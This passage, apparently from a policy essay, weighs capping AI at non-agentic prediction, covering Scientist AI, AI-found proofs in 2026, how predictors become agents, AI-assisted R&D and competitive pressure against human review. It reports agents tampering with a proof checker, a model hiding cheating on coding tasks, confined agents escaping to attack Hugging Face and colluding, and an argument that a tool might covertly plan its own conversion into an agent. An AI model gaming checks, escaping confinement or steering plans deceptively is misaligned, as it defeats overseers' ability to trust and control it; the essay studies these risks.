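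Bengio and colleagues propose a similar division of labor for Scientist AI. In an appendix to their 2026 paper, they respond to the objection that a competitive system would have to run experiments, ask questions and adapt as it went. They argue that the whole system can do this information gathering while the Predictor has no goals. People or auditable scaffold code would decide to search a database or run a simulation, and the Predictor would use the result as further evidence. In the valve example, the Predictor would estimate the chance of a leak at each setting, and a few lines of code would test the setting where that chance was closest to 50 percent.

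The design allows a tool only if it makes the answer to the current question more accurate, and new documents must be contextualized before the Predictor uses them. Developers may train a component to choose searches, but they must define its success as reducing the Predictor's error, not as bringing about some result in the world.

Genewein and colleagues warn that a system that aims to minimize its future errors has an incentive to make the world more predictable, or to steer users toward easier questions. This incentive should be weaker if a search is judged only by how much it improves the answer to a question someone has already asked.

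The appendix is a good reply to Gwern's point about choosing data. It is less useful on learning from reward, because Bengio and colleagues rule out training the Predictor on the results of its own actions. According to Gwern, AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human players' moves, but it became superhuman by playing against itself. Scientist AI would have to do without self-play. Its designers also leave the details of tool use to later work, so their reply describes what such a system could look like but doesn't show that it would keep up with agents.

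### How AI systems found the proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the best place to look for superhuman ability without action in the outside world. A computer can check every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean, so nobody has to trust the system that wrote it or carry out a risky plan to see if it works. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they think it means.

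In September 2026 OpenAI resolved one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million prize. It proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, OpenAI used 10,000 autonomous agents running on an unreleased model. The search took about 88 hours, according to OpenAI's account, quoted in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced roughly 130 billion tokens (fragments of text). Another model then took 17 hours to write and check the proof in Lean.

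The agents could do very little outside their own computers. noze's *Navier-Stokes and augmented intellectual work* lists just two tools, a stored copy of the internet and the ability to run code.

Anthropic described a smaller search in more detail a month earlier. An employee who was not a mathematician asked a research version of Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, says that certain zeros of a function all lie on one line. Claude's first 650 ideas failed. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran 2,400 commands, made thousands of numerical checks and refereed one another's work. They didn't prove the hypothesis, but they raised the lower bound on the share of these zeros that lie on the line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. The employee mostly contributed encouragement,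 such as "keep going".

Theoretical computer science has had similar results. Genewein and colleagues' list of AI results includes candidate refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve. Anthropic reported in October that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm of its refutation with no human input.

These searches were clearly agentic, because the systems chose which ideas to pursue, wrote programs to test them and dropped the ones that failed. The role of reinforcement learning is harder to establish, because in its account of the zeta result Anthropic explains how it ran the agents but not how it trained the model. OpenAI's researchers were more open about the model that reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models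 Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, they credit the result to general-purpose reinforcement learning and to giving the model more computing power while it works on a problem.

The Decoder reported that the olympiad model took its test without the internet, software tools or code. It reasoned for hours in text alone. So reinforcement learning can produce a model that is strong at mathematics but needs hardly any ability to act after training. A lenient cap might permit such a system, but a strict one would not, because rewarding a model for good proofs gives it a preference about its results.

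The larger searches would also break the ban on unsupervised action, unless regulators made an exception for work inside a sealed computer. That exception would work only if the AI could not get out, and OpenAI had also meant to confine the agents that escaped and attacked Hugging Face.

Mathematical agents can also cheat without leaving their environment. Genewein and colleagues describe a case study in which agents had to prove increasingly hard conjectures at a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied it. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organizers and eventually staged a boycott. A checker protects people from false proofs only if the agents cannot tamper with the checker or the problem.

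People had a larger part in two other results. The more famous is the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced on November 20. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge started with an easier version of the problem, then steered the work toward a setting where he hoped to combine two ideas. He credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, and two organizations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. This is the best evidence that a person can direct AI step by step and still get an extraordinary result, at least if that person is an exceptional mathematician.

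The other is a computer-checked version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which mathematicians had expected to take years. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents finished it in 11 days. They worked from existing human mathematics and used Prove2Me, a platform built by a team that included researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. The platform arranges the project as a tree of statements linked by Lean proofs, so that people and agents can work on different branches in parallel (DAPLab, 2026). Ordinary software thus did some of the planning, much as Bengio's scaffold would, but the workers on each branch were still agents.

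Two attempts on fluid equations differed in too many ways for a comparison to measure the value of autonomy. Willison recounts that Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster worked with AI models for almost a year before their own breakthrough on related problems, whereas OpenAI's agents needed less than four days. OpenAI also used a stronger model and an enormous amount of computing power. It began after hearing rumors that someone had solved two of the prize problems, and it could not rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models.

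A fairer test would give a goal-free Predictor the same computing power, search code and proof checker as one of these agents. LawZero has not yet demonstrated a working Predictor, so no one can run this test yet. So far, the proofs show that superhuman results don't require much power to act on the world, but not that a system can reach them without reinforcement learning or long unsupervised searches.

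### When the answer needs an experiment

Systems that learn from reward may look more capable in mathematics than they would in other fields. The research firm SemiAnalysis notes that reinforcement learning has worked best for language models in areas like mathematics and coding, where a program can verify success. A proof checker can check many attempts in the time it takes a biologist to grow one culture of cells. Rewards in biology are therefore too scarce to provide much training, which reduces one advantage of agents. But the choice of the next experiment matters more when each result takes so long to get.

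How much a cap would slow this down depends on the experiment. If each valve test takes a week, ten one-hour reviews add almost nothing to the ten weeks of testing. If a test takes one second and costs nothing, the engineer can run all 1,023 in about 17 minutes with a single approval. Human review is a serious handicap only when running every test would be too expensive but each test is so quick that the reviews take up most of the time, as with a one-minute test that destroys an expensive sample.

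Agents have to wait for slow experiments too. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions take a certain amount of time no matter how clever the chemist is, and that nobody can simulate a new organism or the weather precisely over long periods.

They also discuss a more fundamental obstacle they call the abstraction barrier. A model trained only on writing from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation. If today's models likewise only recombine human concepts, they may need to form new ones from raw data and by interacting with the world. Claude's result on the zeta function doesn't refute this, since it combined several mathematicians' work.

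The barrier is a hypothesis, but if it is real, it could be a bigger problem for Scientist AI than for agents. The Predictor could study measurements from experiments that people had run, but its developers could not reward it for discoveries made by running its own.

### Advice and action

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI "may not strictly require an agentic formulation to achieve superhuman performance". But they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents, because of economic and practical pressure to reduce human oversight. Their first claim is about what is possible in theory, and they support it with proposals such as oracles and Scientist AI, not with a working system.

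The line between question-answering systems and agents is blurred. If the world persists from one question to the next, a system that answers questions is itself a limited agent whose only actions are pieces of text.

Their idea of intelligence makes it harder for a capped system to qualify as superintelligent. They draw on the Legg–Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over every task a computer could represent, giving simpler tasks more weight. Many of these tasks require action, and a system that can only answer questions would do badly at them however much it knew. They call a system superintelligent only if it outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.

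Whether a capped system could meet that standard depends on whether good advice counts as doing the task. When the task is to produce a proof, a forecast or the design of a molecule, the answer is the whole task, so a cap on action doesn't make the system any worse at it. But when a task requires fast action, such as defending a computer network, a capped system might understand the attack better than any human expert and still defend the network less well than a less intelligent agent that could respond at once.

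## Would a capped system stay capped?

If a system understood a cyberattack better than any expert but had to wait for people to act, its owners would be tempted to let it respond directly. Competition and customers will affect whether they do. How hard the change would be depends on the technical differences between a capped system and an agent.

### Turning a predictor into an agent

A short program can make an agent out of a system that only estimates probabilities. In outline, it looks like this:

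```
goal = "the regulator has approved the drug"

repeat until the goal is met:
    list some actions that are possible now
    for each action:
        ask the Predictor how likely the goal is if someone takes it
    carry out the action with the highest probability
    add what happened to the Predictor's evidence
```

Suppose the Predictor gives the drug a 31 percent chance of approval if the company runs a larger trial, 34 percent if it hires a better statistician, and 52 percent if it hides the results of patients who did badly. The program hides those results. The Predictor reports its actual estimates and has no preference among the three actions. The program's first line sets the goal, and its instruction to carry out the highest-scoring action determines the decision.

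The loop also needs something to suggest actions, since no program could consider every possible one. An ordinary language model could suggest 20 at each step, so a project of 500 steps would need 10,000 predictions, which is not many for a commercial system. The Predictor also has to distinguish what an action causes from what usually goes with it. Patients who see three specialists die more often than patients who see none, but mainly because they were sicker to begin with. A program that missed this would keep patients away from specialists. Bengio and colleagues include causal models in their design so that the Predictor gets such questions right. This makes its advice more reliable, but it also makes the Predictor more useful as part of an agent.

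Changing "carry out" to "show a person" would restore the cap. The model is identical in both versions, so testing the model alone couldn't show whether the system is capped. The cap therefore depends on the whole deployment, which includes the code around the model, the accounts and machines that code can reach, and the people who are supposed to approve each step. Even if a company kept a Predictor on its own servers and gave it no tools, a customer's software might still act on every answer. If the company published the model's parameters, anyone with enough hardware could write and run the loop.

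Anyone with the parameters of a model trained only to predict text could also turn it into an agent through reinforcement learning, though this is a slower method.

Developers might also weaken the cap unintentionally, even if prediction itself produces no hidden optimizer. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, an online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. One of its examples is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks and, according to users, sometimes hid the cheating. This is evidence that a model can learn to exploit a reward, but not that it has a drive to act in the world. Still, it suggests that a developer could unintentionally give a model preferences by rewarding it for better answers, even without adding any tools.

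### When the best plan is to build an agent

A capped system might recommend being turned into an agent. In *Tools want to become agents*, Stuart Armstrong imagines asking a tool for the best realistic plan to achieve some goal with the resources available. Good plans use those resources effectively, and one of those resources is the AI itself, which may be smarter than anyone on the project. He concludes that for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and that this plan gets better as the tool gets smarter.

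Armstrong suggests that the tool might propose a complicated plan that produces an agent as a side effect, rather than openly recommending one. Depending on how people had programmed its preferences, it might also be motivated to hide what the plan would do.

One commenter objected that tools are passive by default, and that a tool told to do a limited task and stop would be disobeying if it created another agent to pursue the task. Armstrong replied that a tool can follow that instruction by suggesting a plan and stopping, and the plan can still be to turn the tool into an agent. The commenter was unconvinced, pointing out that Google Maps does not give the route to Timbuktu when someone asks the way to Tunbridge Wells.

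The objection is right about the word "want". A tool would hide its plan only if it preferred that the plan go ahead, so Armstrong's warning about deception already assumes some agency. But a tool can rank a plan first without preferring anything. Suppose a Predictor estimates that a hospital has a 60 percent chance of halving its infections if staff act on the recommendations, and an 85 percent chance if software acts on them directly. If both estimates are accurate, the Predictor is working as intended, and the hospital has a good reason to remove the cap.

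Armstrong's argument also requires the tool to recognize that it is one of the available resources. Another commenter thought this ability to reason about changes to itself might turn a tool into an agent. A route planner lacks this ability, but a superhuman system that had learned about AI would probably have it, and its designers could hardly avoid teaching it about AI if they wanted its help with AI safety.

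A third commenter asked how to keep people from making a tool more of an agent when "each little bit seems like a good idea at the time". Karnofsky had expected this to happen with data collection, and recent figures suggest why such steps are hard to resist. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report from September 2026, Anthropic screens every action that agents take on its main internal platform, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. Someone who reviewed 1,000 random actions would have had a 98 percent chance of finding none that had been blocked, and might reasonably have concluded that reviewing them was a waste of time. But the agents took more than a billion actions that month, so the screening blocked more than 21,000.

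### How long would conversion take?

Nobody has built a superhuman predictor, so nobody can directly measure how long it would take to turn one into an agent. The best evidence is the history of language models, which changed from text predictors into agents between 2020 and 2026.

OpenAI began offering access to GPT-3, a text predictor, in June 2020. Within weeks, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it work autonomously. In 2023, Auto-GPT and similar programs put a much stronger model in a loop and let it choose its own subtasks, but they mostly failed. Some observers concluded that intelligence and agency were less closely linked than safety researchers had expected, because models that knew a great deal still did nothing until someone prompted them. Others replied that people had started turning the models into agents almost immediately and would keep trying until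 it worked.

Making the agents reliable took much longer. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's employees spent 2023 to 2025 copying short pieces of code from a chat window into their files. Coding agents then began to edit whole files, and by mid-2026 agents were running code and delegating hours of work to other agents. In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 could complete tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete 12-hour tasks, a 180-fold increase in two years.

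Connecting a predictor to a computer thus took weeks, but making the result useful took about five years. Doing both today should take much closer to weeks than to five years. Developers now have training methods, practice tasks and scaffolds that did not exist in 2020, and a superhuman predictor would start with far more knowledge than GPT-3. It would still lack practice at acting, including recovering from its own mistakes.

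The conversion time also depends on how the developers imposed the cap. The times in this table are rough estimates for an organization that already has the model's parameters and plenty of computing power.

| Capped system | What conversion requires | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| An existing agent without its tools | Giving the tools back | Hours |
| A goal-free predictor, used in a loop | Writing the loop and connecting it to tools | Days to weeks |
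| A goal-free predictor, retrained to act | Practice tasks, a way to score them and a lot of computing power | Months |
| A narrow program such as AlphaFold | Building a general model | Years |

The leading models are already agents, so a cap that governments imposed on them now would be of the first kind. Scientist AI would be harder to convert into an agent because its developers would never have trained it to act, and because it is meant to treat an instruction as something a person said rather than as an order to follow. Converting it would probably take only weeks or months longer than reconnecting an ordinary agent. Anyone relying on the cap would have about that long to notice a violation and respond.

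### Stored-up planning ability

If tools can be converted into agents quickly, the first agents to appear after a long cap could be unusually dangerous. People once expected agents to improve gradually, so that the early ones would have no more influence than an ordinary person. Under a cap, tools would keep getting better at planning and forecasting while agents did not improve. A new agent could then use all of that ability at once, either because it was converted from a tool or because it could query one. This resembles a "hardware overhang", in which computing power accumulates until someone writes software that can exploit it.

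Tools that reach human-level planning may contribute most to this danger. People can already plan at that level, so such a tool helps them less than it would help an agent that plans badly. Improvements beyond the human level would help both people and such agents.

Perhaps developers should build agents sooner and strengthen tools more slowly, so that dangerous behavior appears while agents are still weak. The incidents of 2026 lend this some support. A strict cap would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but researchers would have learned much less about how agents collude and hide their actions. A cap on commercial use would still let developers study agents in sealed environments, although the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also supposed to be confined to a sealed environment.

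Drexler drew the opposite conclusion. If strong tools come first, people can use them to prepare for the agents that follow. Software security is an encouraging example. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software. Mythos Preview can work on its own for many hours, but a capped system could also search code for flaws and report them. Anthropic says finding flaws is no longer the main constraint, because people cannot fix them fast enough.

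The tools therefore make society safer only if people finish preparing before someone converts one into an autonomous agent. If securing the most important software takes three years and the first illegal conversion happens after one year, the attacker gets a superhuman planner while many of the flaws remain. The defenders might also be worse off than if they had obedient agents, since a person would have to approve each of their steps while the attacker moved quickly. A government could reduce this risk by exempting defensive systems from the cap, but it would then have to keep some agents ready.

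### Improving the next model instead

A ban on self-modification would most clearly apply to systems that keep learning after release. Axios' *Models that improve on their own are AI's next big thing* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind was exploring whether models could do this. But an AI can improve its successor without changing itself. A version of Claude with fixed parameters can write training code for the next version, run experiments and help choose among the results.

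This already accounts for much of the work at Anthropic. KSL reported in August 2026 that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development and collaborated on more than 90 percent, but did none of it fully autonomously. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July. Claude investigated how much AI had contributed to each type of task, and a separate Claude model rated that contribution on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By this measure, Claude had led less than 1 percent of the work in February. The figures depend on the judgment of Anthropic's own models, but such a large change is unlikely to be only a rating error.

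Anthropic's stock-market filing contains similar figures for code. According to 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September, and in the third quarter each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic had warned earlier in the year that counting lines of code overstates productivity, but the count is still relevant to supervision. If engineers spend as many hours on code as they did in 2024, each line now gets about one forty-fifth of the attention it got then.

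AI does much of the checking too. A Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code, and the company estimates that this reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused past failures of its chatbot website. IT之家 reports that another monitoring system flags about 100,000 agent conversations a week, and about 50 of those reach a human reviewer. Claude can therefore write, check and help monitor the work that produces its successor without breaking a literal ban on self-modification.

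Google also relies on AI for most of its new code, but its engineers have to approve the results. According to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026), chief executive Sundar Pichai put AI's share at 75 percent in April 2026, up from 50 percent the previous fall. The figure doesn't show how closely the engineers read each change. In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses that term for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much weaker than AI that builds them by itself.

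METR, an outside investigator, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

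The cap's ban on unsupervised action might slow this process more than its ban on self-modification would. The amount of code per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat through 2024, when staff had chatbots that could only suggest code, and began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run it. More capable advisers might have a larger effect. Anthropic took 129 moments when its researchers were about to pursue an unproductive direction and asked Claude models what to do next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 percent of the time. A capped system could also give this kind of advice. The test doesn't show that the model has better judgment overall, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had gone wrong.

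A capped system could help people build agents sooner, or help build its own replacement. Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to assist with research on safer and smarter systems, but they forbid any training update that depends on the effects of the Predictor's released answers. If engineers followed the Predictor's advice on training the next Predictor, the new training would depend on those answers. The researchers would need to say which kinds of advice the rule allows.

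A stronger ban would cover AI's role in building any advanced model, not just in changing itself. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), written for Anthropic, argues that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight", which leaves open how much oversight is enough. The scale Anthropic used offers some possible limits. If regulators had prohibited only fully autonomous AI research, Anthropic would have had to change nothing in August 2026. If they had also prohibited research that AI leads, the company would have had to reorganize about a quarter of its work. Prohibiting close collaboration with AI as well would have raised that share to more than 90 percent.

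## Would competition push people out of the loop?

A company that makes its AI wait for human approval gives its rivals a chance to move faster. Gwern argues that this disadvantage grows as AI improves, so competition will eventually lead companies to drop human review even where it does some good.

### The slowest step

The argument relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster. If human review takes a share h of the original time, and AI makes everything else s times faster, then

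speedup = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If review takes a fraction h of the time, faster AI can never speed up the whole process by more than a factor of 1 ÷ h. Even infinitely fast AI makes the process at most ten times faster if review takes 10 percent of the time, and at most twice as fast if review takes half.

| Review's share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest infinitely fast |
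|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |
| 10 percent | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 50 percent | 1.8 times | 1.98 times | 2 times |

Suppose a law firm needs 100 hours to check a company's contracts, including ten for a partner's review. AI that does the other work 100 times faster cuts the total to 10.9 hours, nearly all of it the partner's. Making the AI another ten times faster would save less than an hour, while dropping the review would save ten hours and make the job about 12 times faster. If the review had taken 50 of the original 100 hours, dropping it would make the AI-assisted job about 100 times faster. Gwern concludes that a firm might reasonably replace the human with an AI that is worse in many respects, as long as it is much faster or cheaper.

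Genewein and colleagues expect something similar across the economy. If many intellectual tasks still need people, those tasks will become bottlenecks, and the pressure to automate them will rise.

But Amdahl's law limits only how fast a single job can go. The law firm could keep increasing its output by hiring more partners. Ten partners could review ten sets of contracts at once, though each client would still wait ten hours and the firm would have more salaries to pay. Competition therefore works against human review most strongly where the first to act wins. Where clients care mainly about price, review is another expense, which a firm can afford if clients will pay for what it adds.

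### Does the reviewer improve the result?

A reviewer catches some of the AI's mistakes but also overrules some correct answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she fixes 40 percent of the errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct answers. If the AI is wrong 20 percent of the time, she fixes 8 answers in 100 and spoils 2.4. If it is wrong 5 percent of the time, she fixes 2 and spoils almost 3. At these rates, she improves the results only if the AI is wrong more than about 7 percent of the time.

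Chess went through such a crossover. In "advanced chess", people compete with computers as partners. According to Gwern, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to check for blunders. By the early 2000s the programs did most of the playing, while people, often not grandmasters, added a lot by choosing among the suggested moves. From around 2007, human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games, and people now mostly help prepare openings. But chess has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can learn to do without human judgment more completely than it could in law or medicine.

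Gwern makes the same point about airline pilots, whose errors now account for most accidents. This evidence is weaker, because accident figures leave out the crashes that pilots prevented.

The broadest evidence predates today's models. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores.

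| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 |
| Team against whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The same, where people were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, where the AI was better than people | −0.54 |

One set of experiments used the same procedure for different tasks. In identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 90 percent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference.

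If this pattern held generally, adding a person to a superhuman system would make its results worse. But the results varied greatly between experiments, and according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), they mostly concern simple classifiers, not modern language models. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person also made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. Those teams did slightly better than people or AI alone, but the difference was not statistically significant.

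### Doctors and programmers

The most informative newer trials are in medicine. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes one from 2024 in which doctors with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74 percent for doctors without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested whether a better way for doctors and AI to work together would help. They gave 70 American doctors the same written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the doctor's and comment on the disagreements. Doctors without AI averaged 75 percent. Those who gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's averaged 82 percent, and those who saw the AI's first averaged 85 percent. The AI alone averaged 87 percent, not significantly different from the teams' scores.

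The teamwork thus removed most of the earlier penalty, but the doctors did not measurably improve on the AI, and each case took them 10 to 11 minutes. When doctors answered first and then consulted the AI, their decisions about the final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36 percent of cases and got worse in 8 percent.

Under the model in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026), a human-AI team is more accurate than either member alone if the person weighs all the evidence correctly and knows something the AI doesn't. Real people often misjudge how much the AI's evidence overlaps with their own, or trust the AI too little. When they do, a more capable AI can make the team less accurate.

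Everett and colleagues saw such an overlap arise unintentionally. The AI was supposed to analyze each case independently, but it apparently repeated diagnoses it had read from the doctor. In a sample of 58 cases, its analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the doctor had gone first, but only 3 percent when the AI had.

*Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. The AI outperformed 78 percent of the radiologists, but its help did not improve their performance on average. They seem to have trusted it too little. Rajpurkar proposes letting AI read the scans it is confident about and leaving the rest to doctors, which would take people out of the loop for the easier cases.

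There is also evidence that people still have something to add. Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which mixed groups did better than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different kinds of mistakes. However, these groups pooled several opinions, so the result may not apply when one tired doctor has a veto.

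None of these trials tested whether reviewers can stop rare, very harmful actions, which is the main thing a cap needs from them. If an AI recommended something disastrous once in 10,000 cases, a trial with 254 cases, the number Everett and colleagues analyzed, would have about a 97 percent chance of including no such recommendation. A reviewer who slightly lowers the average score could therefore still be worth having. But human review can also fail. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Consilium*, cite an experiment in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not fix the problem.

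The best-known trials with programmers measure how much AI helps people, but they can't show how much people help AI, because no agent worked unaided. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers (Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* describes the design), and AI made them 19 percent slower. In METR (2026), a follow-up, returning developers were an estimated 18 percent faster with AI and new recruits 4 percent faster, but the range for each estimate included no effect. METR considers these newer figures unreliable, because many developers now refuse to work without AI, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

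Records of software projects show whether people still check what agents write. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) reports that 79 percent of the code changes proposed by agents in one large collection, and 49 percent in another, went into the software with no outside comment or review. Some developers may have read the code without leaving a record. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports that when agents' changes are reviewed, the reviewers are usually other agents or a mix of agents and people.

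*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that the average project accepted 34.5 percent of agents' changes without human review, only slightly more than the 30.5 percent for people's changes. It also found that review of agents' work has been getting more common. So programmers were already skipping reviews before they used agents, and competition has not yet made them stop reviewing.

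Replacing human reviewers with AI can also have drawbacks. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 proposed changes and found that projects accepted 45 percent of those reviewed only by AI, compared with 68 percent of those reviewed only by people. Much of the AI's feedback was noise. The gap may partly reflect which changes people chose to review, and acceptance is only a rough sign of quality.

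### A race between two developers

Two rival developers may each have a reason to remove the cap, even if both would prefer a world with it. The numbers in this table are invented, and each combines a developer's profits with its own share of the danger.

| | B keeps the cap | B removes the cap |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the cap** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 1, B gets 8 |
| **A removes the cap** | A gets 8, B gets 1 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

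If B keeps the cap, A gains 2 by removing it. If B removes it, A gains 3 by doing the same. B faces the same choice, so both remove the cap and get 4 each, although they would have got 6 each by keeping it.

Anything that makes removal expensive, such as lawsuits or lost customers, changes the result.

| Cost to a developer of removing the cap | What happens |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Both remove it |
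| Between 2 and 3 | Each keeps it if confident that the other will |
| More than 3 | Both keep it, whatever they expect of each other |

Mutual restraint is therefore stable without a regulator once the cost exceeds 2, but below 3 it depends on developers trusting each other to hold back. If lawsuits and lost customers cost a developer only 1, a regulator has to add an expected penalty of more than 1 to make restraint possible, or more than 2 to make it certain. If the regulator catches one violation in five, it would have to set fines above 5 to make restraint possible, or above 10 to make it certain.

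Rivals who meet repeatedly may keep to the cap without a regulator. Suppose each keeps the cap until the other removes it, and then removes its own for good. A developer that cheats gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later one, so it expects to end up worse off if the chance of each further round is above 50 percent. If the other developer needs two rounds to notice, that chance has to be above 71 percent. If a short lead could be decisive, there may be no later rounds in which to punish cheating. The problem is worse if an owner could convert a capped predictor into an agent in weeks, because rivals would have little time to notice.

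Someone who trusts obedient agents would dispute the model's assumption that two autonomous developers end up worse off than two capped ones. If obedience training works well enough to raise the 4s in the bottom right corner of the table to 7s, both developers do better without the cap, and the pressure to remove it is ordinary, useful competition. Even then, the table leaves out the public, who would share the danger without choosing it.

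### Fast trading and armed drones

High-frequency trading firms use algorithms to react to prices within a small fraction of a second. Gwern supposes that a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, so even a perfect algorithm could only double the firm's speed. This understates the overseer's share of the delay, because a person needs roughly a quarter of a second just to react to a signal, and a fast algorithm could trade hundreds of times in that period.

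Firms have accepted the risk of taking people out of the loop. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out unwanted orders for about 45 minutes and cost the company more than $400 million. Gwern considers such a failure unsurprising, since no firm could stay profitable with many people in its loop, and people outside it struggle to find the fault before losses mount. Regulators later fined Knight for lacking adequate automatic limits on its orders, but did not require a person to approve each trade. People moved from judging individual decisions to setting limits in advance, which suits an obedient agent better than a capped system.

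But society might lose little from a cap on trading algorithms. Much of the profit from being a millisecond faster comes at the expense of slower traders. If an exchange matched orders in batches, say once a second, the advantage of speed would mostly disappear. Exchanges and regulators can impose a rule like this because they control the markets where all the competitors trade.

Armies have no such referee. Gwern, whose evidence is mostly from the 2010s, says an American drone program struggled to hire and keep enough pilots, and that operational pressure was leading its human overseers to approve decisions with little scrutiny. The Pentagon had promised always to keep a person in the loop, but by 2019, according to Gwern, it had begun discussing in its papers autonomous weapons that people would only audit afterward.

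Jamming, as well as speed, pushes militaries to let drones act without approval. If an enemy jams the radio link to the operator, a drone that has to wait for approval becomes useless. A government can still forbid its forces to use weapons that choose their own targets, and may have good moral and legal reasons to. But if it expects to lose battles as a result, it is in the position of developer A facing a rival that has already removed the cap, and only an agreement with that rival can change the payoffs.

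### What keeps people in the loop?

Most businesses are under less pressure than traders or armies, and many have someone who must answer for the results. A doctor who signs a prescription or an engineer who certifies a bridge can lose their license for a bad decision, and blaming the software probably wouldn't help them much.

The protection this provides depends on how often AI makes errors and who pays for them. Suppose a reviewer costs $20 per decision and catches half of all errors.

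| Situation | Chance of an error | Loss to the company | What review saves it | Worth $20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable AI | 1 in 1,000 | $50,000 | $25 | Yes |
| Better AI | 1 in 10,000 | $50,000 | $2.50 | No |
| Catastrophe, with the company paying in full | 1 in a billion | $100 billion | $50 | Yes |
| The same catastrophe, but the company has only $1 billion | 1 in a billion | $1 billion | 50 cents | No |

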